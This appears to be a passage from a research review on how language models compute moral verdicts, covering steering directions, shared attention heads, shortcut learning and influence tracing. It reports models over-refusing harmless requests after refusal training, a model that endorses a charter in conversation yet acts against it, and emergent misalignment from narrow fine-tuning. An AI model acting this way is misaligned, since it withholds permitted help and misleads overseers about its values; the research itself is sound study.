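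Some of the five directions are also more distinct than others. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable, and in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity were more clearly distinct.

Post-training changed this structure differently across models. It made care easier to separate in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also made the Llama directions more consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, a direction pointed the wrong way at 33% of layers on average, meaning that the moral posts scored below the baseline. Post-training reduced this to 4%, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it reduced it from 25% to 3%.

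Yu and colleagues then steered the models and gave them a standard questionnaire that scores each foundation on a scale from 1 to 5. They varied the push from −20% to +20% of the hidden state's usual length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with the push. Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer and the Qwen models harder. In Llama 8B, for example, post-training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42, so the strongest push moved the score by about 0.28 points instead of 0.08.

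The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive because of how Yu and colleagues chose the layers. For each combination, they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that gave a good straight line, so a combination counted as a success if any layer worked. Running the same search on random directions would show how often that happens by chance. The slopes also cover only the matching foundation's score, so they can't distinguish an effect specific to that foundation from a push that made the model agree more with every statement.

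A further experiment partly answers that worry. Yu and colleagues steered the models along the direction from authority to care and gave them a different questionnaire about values, scored to cancel out any general tendency to agree. On six outcomes that moral psychology links to the two foundations, 76% of the changes went in the expected direction. In four models every outcome changed as expected, including a question on political ideology, while in the base version of Mistral none did.

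Steering at these strengths reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points across the 11 models tested. The check is uninformative for one of them, the post-trained Qwen3 30B, because its accuracy before steering was 26%, and guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%.

In four models, Yu and colleagues also steered with the sum of the ten features closest to each foundation's direction. This moved the questionnaire score more than steering with the original direction did in 17 of 20 cases, but it also lowered the post-trained Llama 8B's MMLU score by up to 3.45 points.

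### Why so many heads look moral

Liga and colleagues asked more narrowly whether the components that cause a model's verdict on a theft are specific to moral judgment or would also produce its verdict on a rude remark. They studied 14 smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, again in base and post-trained versions.

Their first search seemed to find moral heads everywhere. It compared 73 moral pairs with 32 control pairs about such things as the weather in Paris. In the smallest Llama base model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. But the effects of nearly all heads were larger on those pairs, so the comparison revealed little about any single head. Liga and colleagues corrected for this by working with shares. A head's share of the effect on pair $i$ is

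$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

so the shares on each pair add up to 1. If the absolute effects of all heads on the medicine pair add up to 1.80, the head with an effect of 0.09 has a share of 5%. Even on this measure, the ten leading heads carried 1.3 to 2.1 times as much on moral pairs as on controls in 13 of the 14 models.

There were two problems with calling these heads moral circuits. First, the control prompts ended in phrases such as "is typically" instead of "is morally" and had different answer words, so the heads might have been responding to the form of the prompt rather than its moral content. Second, Liga and colleagues had chosen the ten heads for doing well on these moral pairs, so some of that success was bound to be luck that would not carry over to new pairs.

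They therefore wrote new pairs for a second test. Five annotators, who didn't know what each pair was for, said which version was better and by what standard. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 are moral, 107 are about other norms, and 40 are descriptive, with nobody's conduct at issue. On average, annotators rated the moral pairs 2.8 out of 3 for moral relevance and the pairs about other norms 0.2. The table gives a shortened example for each standard.

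| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | Inspecting a tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host |
| Taste | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | Verifying a statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic |

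Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed by just "is", both times after two short example sentences. Liga and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result before running any model on the new pairs.

### Heads that serve every kind of judgment

On the new pairs, the apparent preference for morality disappeared. Liga and colleagues divided the ten heads' share on moral pairs, such as those about cruelty, by their share on pairs about other norms, such as those about a forgotten tent or a badly cut hedge. They had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96).

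The first search might have picked the wrong heads, so Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and the heads chosen on pairs about other norms favoured that kind of pair by 1.01. The researchers therefore found nothing specifically moral by selecting heads on moral pairs.

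The models' preference for the better version depends on the original ten heads. The table gives the median percentage of that preference lost when Liga and colleagues removed those heads.

| Form of the prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences, then "[phrase] is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Example sentences, then "[phrase] is" | 18% | 21% |
| "[phrase] is", with nothing before it | 24% | 22% |
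| "[phrase] is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A question asking if it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| A choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% |

Removing ten random heads usually caused a drop of a few per cent at most. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because when models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. The finding is therefore most secure for judgments that the model expresses in words such as "good" or "wrong".

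The effect was larger on text that Liga and colleagues hadn't written. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half of which the benchmark labels unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. Ten heads are a small fraction of a model, so this is strong evidence that they matter, but more than 60% of the difference remained. The heads write very little directly to the answer, so they must act mainly through later components. Liga and colleagues say they can't yet tell exactly what the heads compute.

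The shared heads also contribute to judgments that don't involve norms. On the 40 descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought, the heads carried a somewhat smaller share than on judgments of conduct. Liga and colleagues suspected the share was smaller because those pairs concern things rather than people, so they added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on judgments of conduct. The heads seem to help the model tell good from bad in general, and somewhat more when a person is involved.

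Steering gave a matching result. Liga and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for unacceptable phrases from the average for acceptable ones, using only pairs about non-moral norms, on topics such as party manners and camping trips. Adding the resulting direction made all 14 models' verdicts more favourable on every kind of pair, so it could make a model more approving of cruelty.

### Features that follow a word

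The autoencoder features gave a different result, but it mainly reflected the wording of the prompts. Liga and colleagues used 14 dictionaries, which are sets of features from separately trained autoencoders, covering seven of their models. Each contained features that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts. On the new pairs, however, these features were also active on descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". Depending on the dictionary, their activity on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99% of their activity on moral ones. Without the final word, "morally", the features were almost inactive, even on phrases about cruelty.

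The features were about four fifths as active when "ethically" replaced the word and half as active when "socially" did. Their response also depended on where the word stood, since "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly more effect than no moral word at all. The models' verdicts don't depend mainly on these features, because the models still prefer the better version of a moral pair when the word is missing and the features are inactive. If they did, this sensitivity to wording and position would be a good reason to doubt the verdicts.

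The dictionaries also miss much of what matters here. Let $d$ be the difference between the hidden states for the two versions of a pair, and $\hat d$ the difference between the autoencoder's two approximations. Liga and colleagues measured how much of $d$ the dictionary captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

A perfect dictionary would score 1. With "morally" in the prompt, the average score was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries, so an approximation showing no difference at all would have been closer. A dictionary can describe "Stealing medicine for a dying child" and "Stealing medicine from a dying child" quite well and still miss the difference between them. Failing to find good moral features in these dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the models have none.

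### Do the two studies conflict?

Yu and colleagues found distinct moral directions, while Liga and colleagues found heads that don't distinguish morality from manners. Both findings can be right because the experiments hold different things fixed.

Yu and colleagues compared scenarios that nearly all describe bad behaviour, some of it immoral and some merely unconventional. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes much of what the scenarios share and leaves the difference in the kind of badness, so this method is suited to finding how a model represents the type of case. In Liga and colleagues' experiment, the two versions of a pair fall under the same standard, and one is better than the other. Patching copies only what differs between the versions, so it is suited to finding how a model separates good from bad. It would miss a head that only detected whether a case is a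 moral matter, because that head would give the same output on both versions and copying it would change nothing.

The models in Liga and colleagues' study represent the type of case. When they were given some examples and asked to complete "[phrase] is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard on 81 to 92% of prompts. This information also has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a lens, a linear approximation of the remaining layers, to find a direction associated with moral words. In seven of these models, removing or exchanging this direction weakened the verdicts on moral pairs by 2 to 11% and affected other pairs less or not at all.

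A simple formula shows how this could work. Let $g$ be how good or bad the act seems by whatever standard applies, and let $k$ be 1 for a moral matter and 0 for any other. Suppose that

$$S = g\,(1 + 0.05\,k)$$

Inspecting $k$ would immediately reveal whether the case was a moral one. Removing $k$ would shrink the gap between the two medicine prompts by about 5% and leave a verdict about manners unchanged. Removing $g$ would eliminate both verdicts. Real models are far more complicated, but the measurements roughly follow this pattern.

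One of Liga and colleagues' steering experiments supports the separation. They built a direction from the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Adding it made every model more likely to call a matter moral when asked. Adding it to prompts for an evaluation lowered the score on every kind of pair, rather than on moral pairs specifically.

The findings are in mild tension over how much the moral directions matter. Yu and colleagues could move the questionnaire scores steadily, but removing the moral direction from Liga and colleagues' models lowered performance by only a few per cent. However, adding a vector up to a fifth as long as the hidden state is a much larger change than removing the component already there. The questionnaire also measures how strongly a model endorses a type of concern, which probably depends more on a representation of that type than a verdict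 on one act does.

The comparison weakens one of Yu and colleagues' conclusions. They take the separate directions as computational support for pluralism in moral psychology, the view that morality has several distinct foundations and doesn't reduce to harm. The directions show that models distinguish betrayal from cruelty as types of case, but a model could do that and still condemn both through one general representation of badness, which is closer to what Liga and colleagues observed.

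### Labels written by other models

Researchers often use another language model to describe what a direction, feature or neuron responds to. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the texts on which each feature was most active, describe what they had in common, and assign a moral foundation if one fitted. Five experts in moral foundations theory then checked the features to which GPT-5.1 had assigned a foundation. They corrected about 8% of the labels, and in rare cases found that GPT-5.1 had referred to content that wasn't in the texts.

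Some of the surviving labels still seem loosely matched to their moral foundations. Fairness includes a feature for the quality of medical evidence, and authority includes one for mentions of assistants and their job titles and another for polite, expert-sounding answers. The authority features may well lie close to that foundation's direction, but they are weak evidence that the model represents authority as a moral concern. Steering is better evidence than the labels, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

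In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) relied throughout on machine-written labels from a tool that lists a model's most active neurons with a generated description of each. The tool was made by the research organisation Transluce. On 54 moral prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had a description related to ethics. For the Heinz dilemma, on which the medicine case is based, three of the ten most active neurons had such a description, and the highest-ranked of them was third. For a prompt that asked the model to rank Haidt's moral foundations, the highest-ranked was 78th, even though the prompt was full of moral vocabulary.

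Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people may make ethics-related neurons rank among the most active. They also give counterexamples, including an abstract question about America's role in the world, for which the highest-ranked ethics neuron was second. They present the work as exploratory. It covers one model, with one recorded response per prompt, and they did not alter any neurons to see whether the verdict would change. The activity scores also combine the prompt with the model's reply, so an "ethics" neuron may have been responding to moral words in the model's own answer. The overall pattern is fragile, because reclassifying a single neuron changes the summary figures for how high the ethics neurons rank.

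Ethics could play a large part in a verdict even if only a low percentage of neuron labels mention it. For example, the danger to a dying child might affect the verdict through neurons that a labelling model would describe as medical. Dasdan and colleagues make this point themselves, and it applies equally to a head that also contributes to judgments about manners.

### Is shared machinery a fault?

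People ordinarily distinguish a wrong from a misfortune, and machinery that responds to a lost raffle much as it responds to a cruel act might confuse the two. The models show signs of this confusion. With the ending "is morally", the median gap between better and worse phrases was 1.00 for moral pairs but still 0.37 for descriptive pairs, so the typical model scores a drought-stricken harvest as somewhat morally worse than a good one. Without "morally", the two gaps were close, at 0.71 and 0.64. Adding the word therefore helps the model distinguish wrongs from misfortunes, but only partly. However, completing the sentence about the harvest is an odd task, and $S$ counts words such as "good" and "bad" that also have non-moral uses.

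Human moral judgment may also come from general machinery. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that people treat morality as a domain separate from convention, while Jonathan Haidt, and later Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, saw moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity to evaluate conduct. Liga and colleagues do not take a side. If Haidt, Sripada and Stich are right, anyone who dismisses a model's verdict because it comes from general machinery would have to dismiss most human verdicts for the same reason.

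Sharing might even help with vindication, because it provides more easy cases on which to test the mechanism. Few people dispute that it is better to inspect a tent than to forget it, or to verify a surprising statistic than to trust it. If the same heads get thousands of such cases right, that is some evidence that they track reasons for and against an act, though they could still be unreliable in judging when need outweighs property.

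On balance, the sharing itself seems neutral. A cause of a verdict needs to be sensitive to what matters morally in the case, and it can be while also doing other work. Dasdan and colleagues propose a similar standard, which they call mechanistic alignment. A model meets it if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its conclusions, and still do when the wording changes. No component has to be exclusively moral. The standard would count against the medicine verdict if $S$ depended on the word "stealing" and not on what happens to the child, whichever heads were involved.

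There is a little direct evidence that models respond to a difference most people would consider morally relevant, which is whether an act harms others or oneself. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins", each made of two pairs that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged the harm to others more strongly than the same harm to oneself, and none showed the reverse. The neurons that had seemed specifically moral don't explain this difference, because removing them weakened both kinds of judgment about equally in most models.

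None of these experiments tests how a model weighs one consideration against another. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs for which at least four of five annotators agreed on which version was better. This was necessary for their purpose, but it excludes most real dilemmas. To study the conflict in the medicine case, researchers could vary how ill the child is and how badly the owner needs the medicine, measure $S$ for each combination, and use patching to find which components carry each consideration. They could then see where the verdict changes from "justified" to "wrong", and whether it changes for a reason that people would accept.

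## Can the data look sound and the mechanism unsound, or the reverse?

A model can learn a bad rule from correctly labelled data or a good rule from carelessly labelled data. In either case, someone who examined only the data would misjudge the model's verdicts.

### One dataset, two rules

Suppose developers train a small model on descriptions of acts, each labelled wrong or acceptable. The acts labelled wrong are exactly those that harm someone, and also exactly those whose descriptions contain the word "theft". All the labels are correct, so a reviewer who read the whole dataset would find nothing to object to.

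Let $h$ be 1 if an act is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $t$ be 1 if the description contains "theft" and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes its approval score as

$$S = 1 - 2\,(w_h h + w_t t)$$

and training adjusts the two weights. Because $h$ and $t$ are always equal in the training data, any weights that add up to 1 give the right scores, −1 for each wrong act and +1 for each acceptable one. With $w_h = 1$ and $w_t = 0$, the model condemns harm. With the weights reversed, it condemns the word. The two rules disagree only about acts unlike any in the training data:

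| Act | In training? | Harm rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Theft" of a pensioner's savings | yes | −1 | −1 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | yes | +1 | +1 |
| "Theft" of one sheet of office printer paper | no | +1 | −1 |
| Turning off a sick tenant's heating | no | −1 | +1 |

The texts don't determine which rule the model learns. At each training step the gradients for the two weights are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its random initial value. The training algorithm can also affect the result. For example, DPO and SimPO produced different stances on immigration from the same comparisons.

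Words are also easier to detect than harm. Suppose the word "theft" produces an internal signal three times as strong as harm does. Its weight then also grows three times as fast, so the word contributes nine times as much to the verdict as harm does. If both weights started at zero, the model would give the printer paper a score of −0.8. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on an easy cue that happens to coincide with the property its developers had in mind.

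Someone who had every training text, in the order the model received them, still couldn't tell which rule the model had learned. If she also had the starting parameters and the training program, she could rerun the training, but then she would have the model itself to examine. The simplest way to examine it is to ask it about the printer paper. That works only if somebody thinks of a case that has either the harm or the word but not both, which is easy here but may be hard with a real corpus.

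A researcher can instead intervene on an ordinary case, such as the theft of the savings. Removing the harm direction from the hidden state while the model processes this case raises the harm rule's score from −1 to +1 and leaves the word rule's score at −1.

### Shortcuts in practice

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created almost exactly this situation with strings of brackets. They trained 270 small networks, of the same general type as language models, to accept some strings and reject others. A network could succeed by checking either that a string had equally many opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested, because every training string passed both checks or failed both. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

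The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Most networks followed one of two rules fairly consistently. The number of layers, the random start and a training setting that keeps weights small influenced which rule a network followed. A few one-layer networks instead accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have misclassified half of the strings they were trained to reject, so they can't have relied on it for familiar strings. A model may therefore judge unfamiliar cases by a rule that its performance in training seems to rule out.

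A similar problem arises when developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless versions. After fine-tuning on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all the harmless versions, and it still refused 71% when ordinary harmless examples were mixed into the fine-tuning.

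The 100% figure is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse everything. In another of Xue and colleagues' tests, a model trained with harmless examples mixed in still refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which have nothing in common with burglary. Better evidence is that the 71% figure fell to 45% as they reworded the harmless requests to be less like the harmful ones. Fine-tuning with 248 harmless examples based on the altered requests, instead of about 22,000 general ones, also reduced refusals of the mathematics problems to 1%.

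*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which models show similar behaviour, refusing safe requests that contain unsafe-looking words. It also cites earlier work that attributes such refusals to attention on those words. A refusal isn't quite a moral verdict, but it depends on a similar distinction. Hardly anyone would object to training a model to refuse to help a burglar, so the data look sound even when the model has learned to react to mentions of filing cabinets.

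Sometimes an earlier stage of training determines which rule a model learns from ambiguous data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a trading world in which a model assigns crews to voyages. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both versions then received the same 8,192 fine-tuning examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the profitable crew 92% of the time.

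A reader of the full record could have predicted that difference, so the record can be more useful than it was in the invented case. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first version's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Anyone judging by the volume of text, or by asking the model about its values, would have expected it to follow the charter. Baines and colleagues inferred the model's motives from its choices without examining its internals, so the result doesn't show how the model computed those choices.

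### One rule, two histories

Suppose two models have identical parameters and both use the harm rule. The first learned it from considered arguments about why harming people is wrong, and the second from raters who spent a few seconds on each text and gave low scores to whatever they found unpleasant. The texts they found unpleasant happened to be the ones that described harm, and by chance the model learned to detect harm rather than unpleasantness.

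There is a good case that the difference in history doesn't matter. The two models will give the same verdict on every prompt, so any mistake by one is also a mistake by the other. If $M$ is a complete description of the mechanism and $D$ is the history of the data, then

$$P(\text{verdict is right} \mid M, D) = P(\text{verdict is right} \mid M)$$

If someone fully understands the rule and can judge for herself whether it is a good one, she learns nothing more about its verdicts from the training history.

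In practice, nobody has a complete description. A researcher who finds a component that responds to harm on the prompts she has tried must judge what it will do on others, and its training history is evidence about that. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a component formed by considered arguments detects harm in general, but a 20% chance for one formed by the hurried ratings, which might have produced a detector of unpleasantness. She then tests each component on prompts where harm and unpleasantness differ, such as a gory operation that saves a life, or a fraud described in polite language. Suppose a detector of harm would pass every test, and a detector of unpleasantness would pass half of them by luck. Each pass then doubles the odds in favour of harm. After five passes, her confidence is about 99% for the first component and 89% for the second. After ten, it is above 99%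 for both, so the history hardly matters.

However, the tests can include only cases that people can judge. If the model must assess harm that is spread over several decades or hidden in a complicated financial scheme, its success with operations and frauds may be little evidence that it will be right. In such cases the gap between 80% and 20% largely remains. Training history therefore matters most where people need to trust the model's rule and can't check its verdicts.

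The respectable history may deserve less than 80%. People have written long, careful arguments for slavery, so careful arguments are valuable only if they are good. The hurried ratings may also deserve more than 20%. Kumar and May describe a parent who punishes a child whenever the parent is angry. If the parent regularly gets angry about lying, stealing and cheating, the punishment teaches the child something about morality, even though anger seems to have nothing to do with moral truth. The raters' distaste could work in the same way if it regularly followed harm, but if the two coincided in only one sample, the model got its verdicts right by luck.

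Training history also matters to a developer who plans to train a successor, because the same hurried ratings, with a different random start, might produce a detector of unpleasantness. Queloz's point about claimed authority implies that history also matters if the developer has falsely advertised the model as having learned from careful moral argument. A user who trusted the second model because of that claim would have lost her reason for trusting it, although the model's rule would be no worse.

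### The four demands applied to each route

Neither route meets all four demands on an account of a verdict's causes, and they fall short in different places.

| Demand | Training data | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is a main basis | Hard to show, because many texts overlap and only retraining measures a group's effect | Easier to show, because researchers can remove a component and measure the change in $S$ |
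| It is sensitive to what matters morally | Weak evidence, because one text contains relevant and irrelevant cues together | Better evidence, because researchers can alter one cue or component at a time |
| The original conditions still hold | Shows what the writers assumed, but not whether the model still uses what they wrote | Shows what the model uses now, but not what conditions its rule was suited to |
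| No relevant reason is missing | Includes the reasons people wrote down, even those the model ignores | Includes only the causes that researchers' tools can detect |

Counting texts can misidentify the main basis of a verdict, since 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. They established this by training the model both with and without those examples. Removing a component takes far less computation than retraining, but it can mislead. When Li and colleagues disabled the networks' selective attention, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The networks apparently had other ways of handling familiar strings. A component that seems unimportant for the medicine prompt could therefore still determine the verdict in a more unusual case. Some attention heads typical of networks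 with the nesting rule even worked against that rule, since those networks applied it better once the heads' attention was disabled.

Researchers can learn a good deal about a model's moral sensitivity from its verdicts alone. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and gave them to four models. Small changes to irrelevant details altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation between repeated runs. Retelling the conflict from another point of view or in more neutral terms altered 24.3%. This larger effect looks like a fault, though a careful judge might have some reason to treat an interested party's account differently from a bystander's.

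In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant stories before moral choices. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, made a small Llama model over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed the moral rule. But compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones did not lower that probability by much more than 10% in any model, so much of the effect came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's conduct did not change significantly. Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of irrelevant disgust on human moral judgment after correcting for publication bias.

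Mechanistic work can help explain why two similar prompts receive different verdicts. Kumar and May think debunking works best on such pairs, like the nearby and distant drowning children, though it leaves open which of the two judgments is mistaken. They mention a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants after a meal and almost none just before one. The study doesn't show whether the judges were too harsh when hungry or too lenient when fed. Likewise, if a model condemns the "theft" of printer paper but approves of "taking" it, and patching shows that the word alone causes the difference, the result still doesn't show which verdict to give up.

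The training data and the mechanism each give only part of the answer to whether the original conditions still hold. Baines and colleagues also trained a model that writes out its reasoning, first on the charter documents and then by reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable crew anyway. Someone who traced those quotations to the charter documents would be right about their source but could still be wrong about what decided the choice. But a researcher who looked only at the mechanism wouldn't learn what kind of trading world the charter's writers had in mind, or whether the charter's rules suit a different one.

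The last demand is the hardest to meet, because a good reason may be one that nobody wrote down and no component computes. Comparing the two accounts can still reveal some omissions. For example, the corpus may discuss whether another patient is waiting for the stolen medicine. If changing that fact in the prompt has no effect on $S$, the model probably does not use a reason that was in its training data.

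### How much one kind of evidence reveals about the other

In the two-weight model, a list of influential texts carries no information about the mechanism, even though influence functions use the trained model's own gradients and might be expected to reveal something about it. The gradients and curvature of the training loss depend only on the sum of $w_h$ and $w_t$, which is 1 under either rule. Every training text therefore has the same influence score for the printer-paper verdict in both models, although the verdicts are opposite.

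Real networks have several layers, and a text can affect a verdict only through signals that the later layers use, so the scores would probably differ between a model with the harm rule and one with the word rule. But the researcher would still have to interpret a list of texts. In the invented dataset, every text about a wrong act describes harm and contains the word "theft", so she couldn't tell whether a text was on the list because of the harm or the word.

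Mechanistic explanations also depend on data, because researchers need texts to label a component or build a direction. If they took those texts from the invented dataset, "harm" and "theft" would be equally good names for the same component. Liga and colleagues found a similar problem when apparently moral features turned out to mostly detect the word "morally". A component's behaviour can also hint at its history, since one that reacts to gore as well as to harm might have formed from ratings like the hurried ones. But if two histories lead to identical parameters, testing the model can't show which one it had.

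Harm and theft are easier to separate in a mechanistic explanation than in one based on training data. A researcher can write a new prompt about printer paper and see which components respond. To learn from the training data whether harm alone would have been enough, she would have to add or remove examples that separate the two and retrain the model, and the result would describe the new model rather than the original.

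## Can training influence be traced through a model's learned features?

In the two-weight model, a ranking of training texts could not show whether the model condemned harm or the word "theft". Several methods published in 2026 start from the mechanism instead. A researcher first identifies a component that produces the verdict, such as a direction that represents harm, and then looks for the training texts that strengthened it. This can separate influences that a trace of the answer would mix together. For example, training on a text that describes harm without using the word "theft" can change the weight on harm but not the weight on the word. These methods would also fail on the invented dataset, because it has no such texts, but a real corpus has many.

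The influence function needs only one substitution. The earlier formula estimates how removing a training example $z$ would change the approval score $S$. Let $c$ measure how strongly the component responds to the prompt. Putting $c$ in place of $S$ gives

$$\Delta c(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\; \nabla_\theta c^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A text that taught the model to sound lenient could have a large effect on $S$ and almost none on $c$. The methods differ mainly in the choice of $c$ and in how much of the formula they keep.

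### Tracing a concept

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) choose a direction $v$, which can be a sparse autoencoder feature or the direction a simple classifier uses to detect some property. The direction's response to a prompt $x$ is $c(x) = v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at one layer.

Kowal and colleagues wanted the trace to depend less on the exact wording of one answer. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and its answer also mentioned identity verification and privacy. They grouped the training texts by the features active in them. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was instead a direction for an "evil" character, the groups with the most weight were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories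 and crime.

That is only one answer, and the features used for grouping came from a different model, so the groups describe the texts rather than the fine-tuned model's computation. Retraining gave some support, though, because removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest.

### From a gradient to a dot product

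Kowal and colleagues also show how their formula reduces to much cheaper ones. Let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the hidden state for a prompt $x$ changes with each parameter, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state for example $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta c(x) = J_x^{\top} v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^{\top} g_z$$

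so, apart from a constant, the score is $v^{\top} J_x H^{-1} J_z^{\top} g_z$. The simplification then takes four steps.

1. Treat the curvature as equal in every direction, so that $H^{-1}$ disappears. This leaves $v^{\top} J_x J_z^{\top} g_z$.
2. Replace $J_x J_z^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $v \cdot g_z$.
3. Training moves the hidden state against $g_z$, roughly towards the state that goes with the training answer $y$ and away from the one that goes with the model's own answer $y'$. Use the difference between those two states in place of $-g_z$:

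$$P(z) = v \cdot \big[h(z, y) - h(z, y')\big]$$

4. Leave out the model's own answer, which gives $F(z) = v \cdot h(z, y)$.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the score $P$, called the projection difference, in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy. A high $P$ predicts that training on the example will strengthen the trait. Kowal and colleagues call $F$ the vector filter.

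The second step saves computation by removing $J_x$, but the prompt enters the formula only through $J_x$, so the score becomes the same for the medicine sentence as for any other. The low-compute methods can therefore estimate which texts would strengthen a harm direction in general, but not which texts are behind one verdict. The third step is a plausible substitution, but it isn't derived, since the difference between two hidden states need not be parallel to the gradient.

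The fourth step drops the comparison with the model's own answer. Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 along $v$, and the model's own answer to the same prompt would have scored 2.9. A second training answer scores 1.5, and the model's own answer would have scored 0.2. The vector filter ranks the first answer higher, although training on it would barely move the model along $v$. Ranking by projection difference puts the second answer first, because its difference is 1.3 and the first answer's is 0.1.

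Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What it scores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on an answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on a direction | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Training answer against the model's own | 142 |
| Vector filter | Training answer alone | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Tracing a concept takes almost exactly as long as tracing an answer.

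### What retraining showed

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning sets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in a narrow area makes a model behave badly more widely. Half of each set was sound, and the other half contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, depending on the set. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixed sets, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

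Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially in every setting. Concept Influence worked best for evil in Qwen on all four datasets, but the projection difference worked better for sycophancy on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Training Qwen on only the top-ranked part of the insecure code gave an evil score about ten times that of the full set, which scored only about 1.

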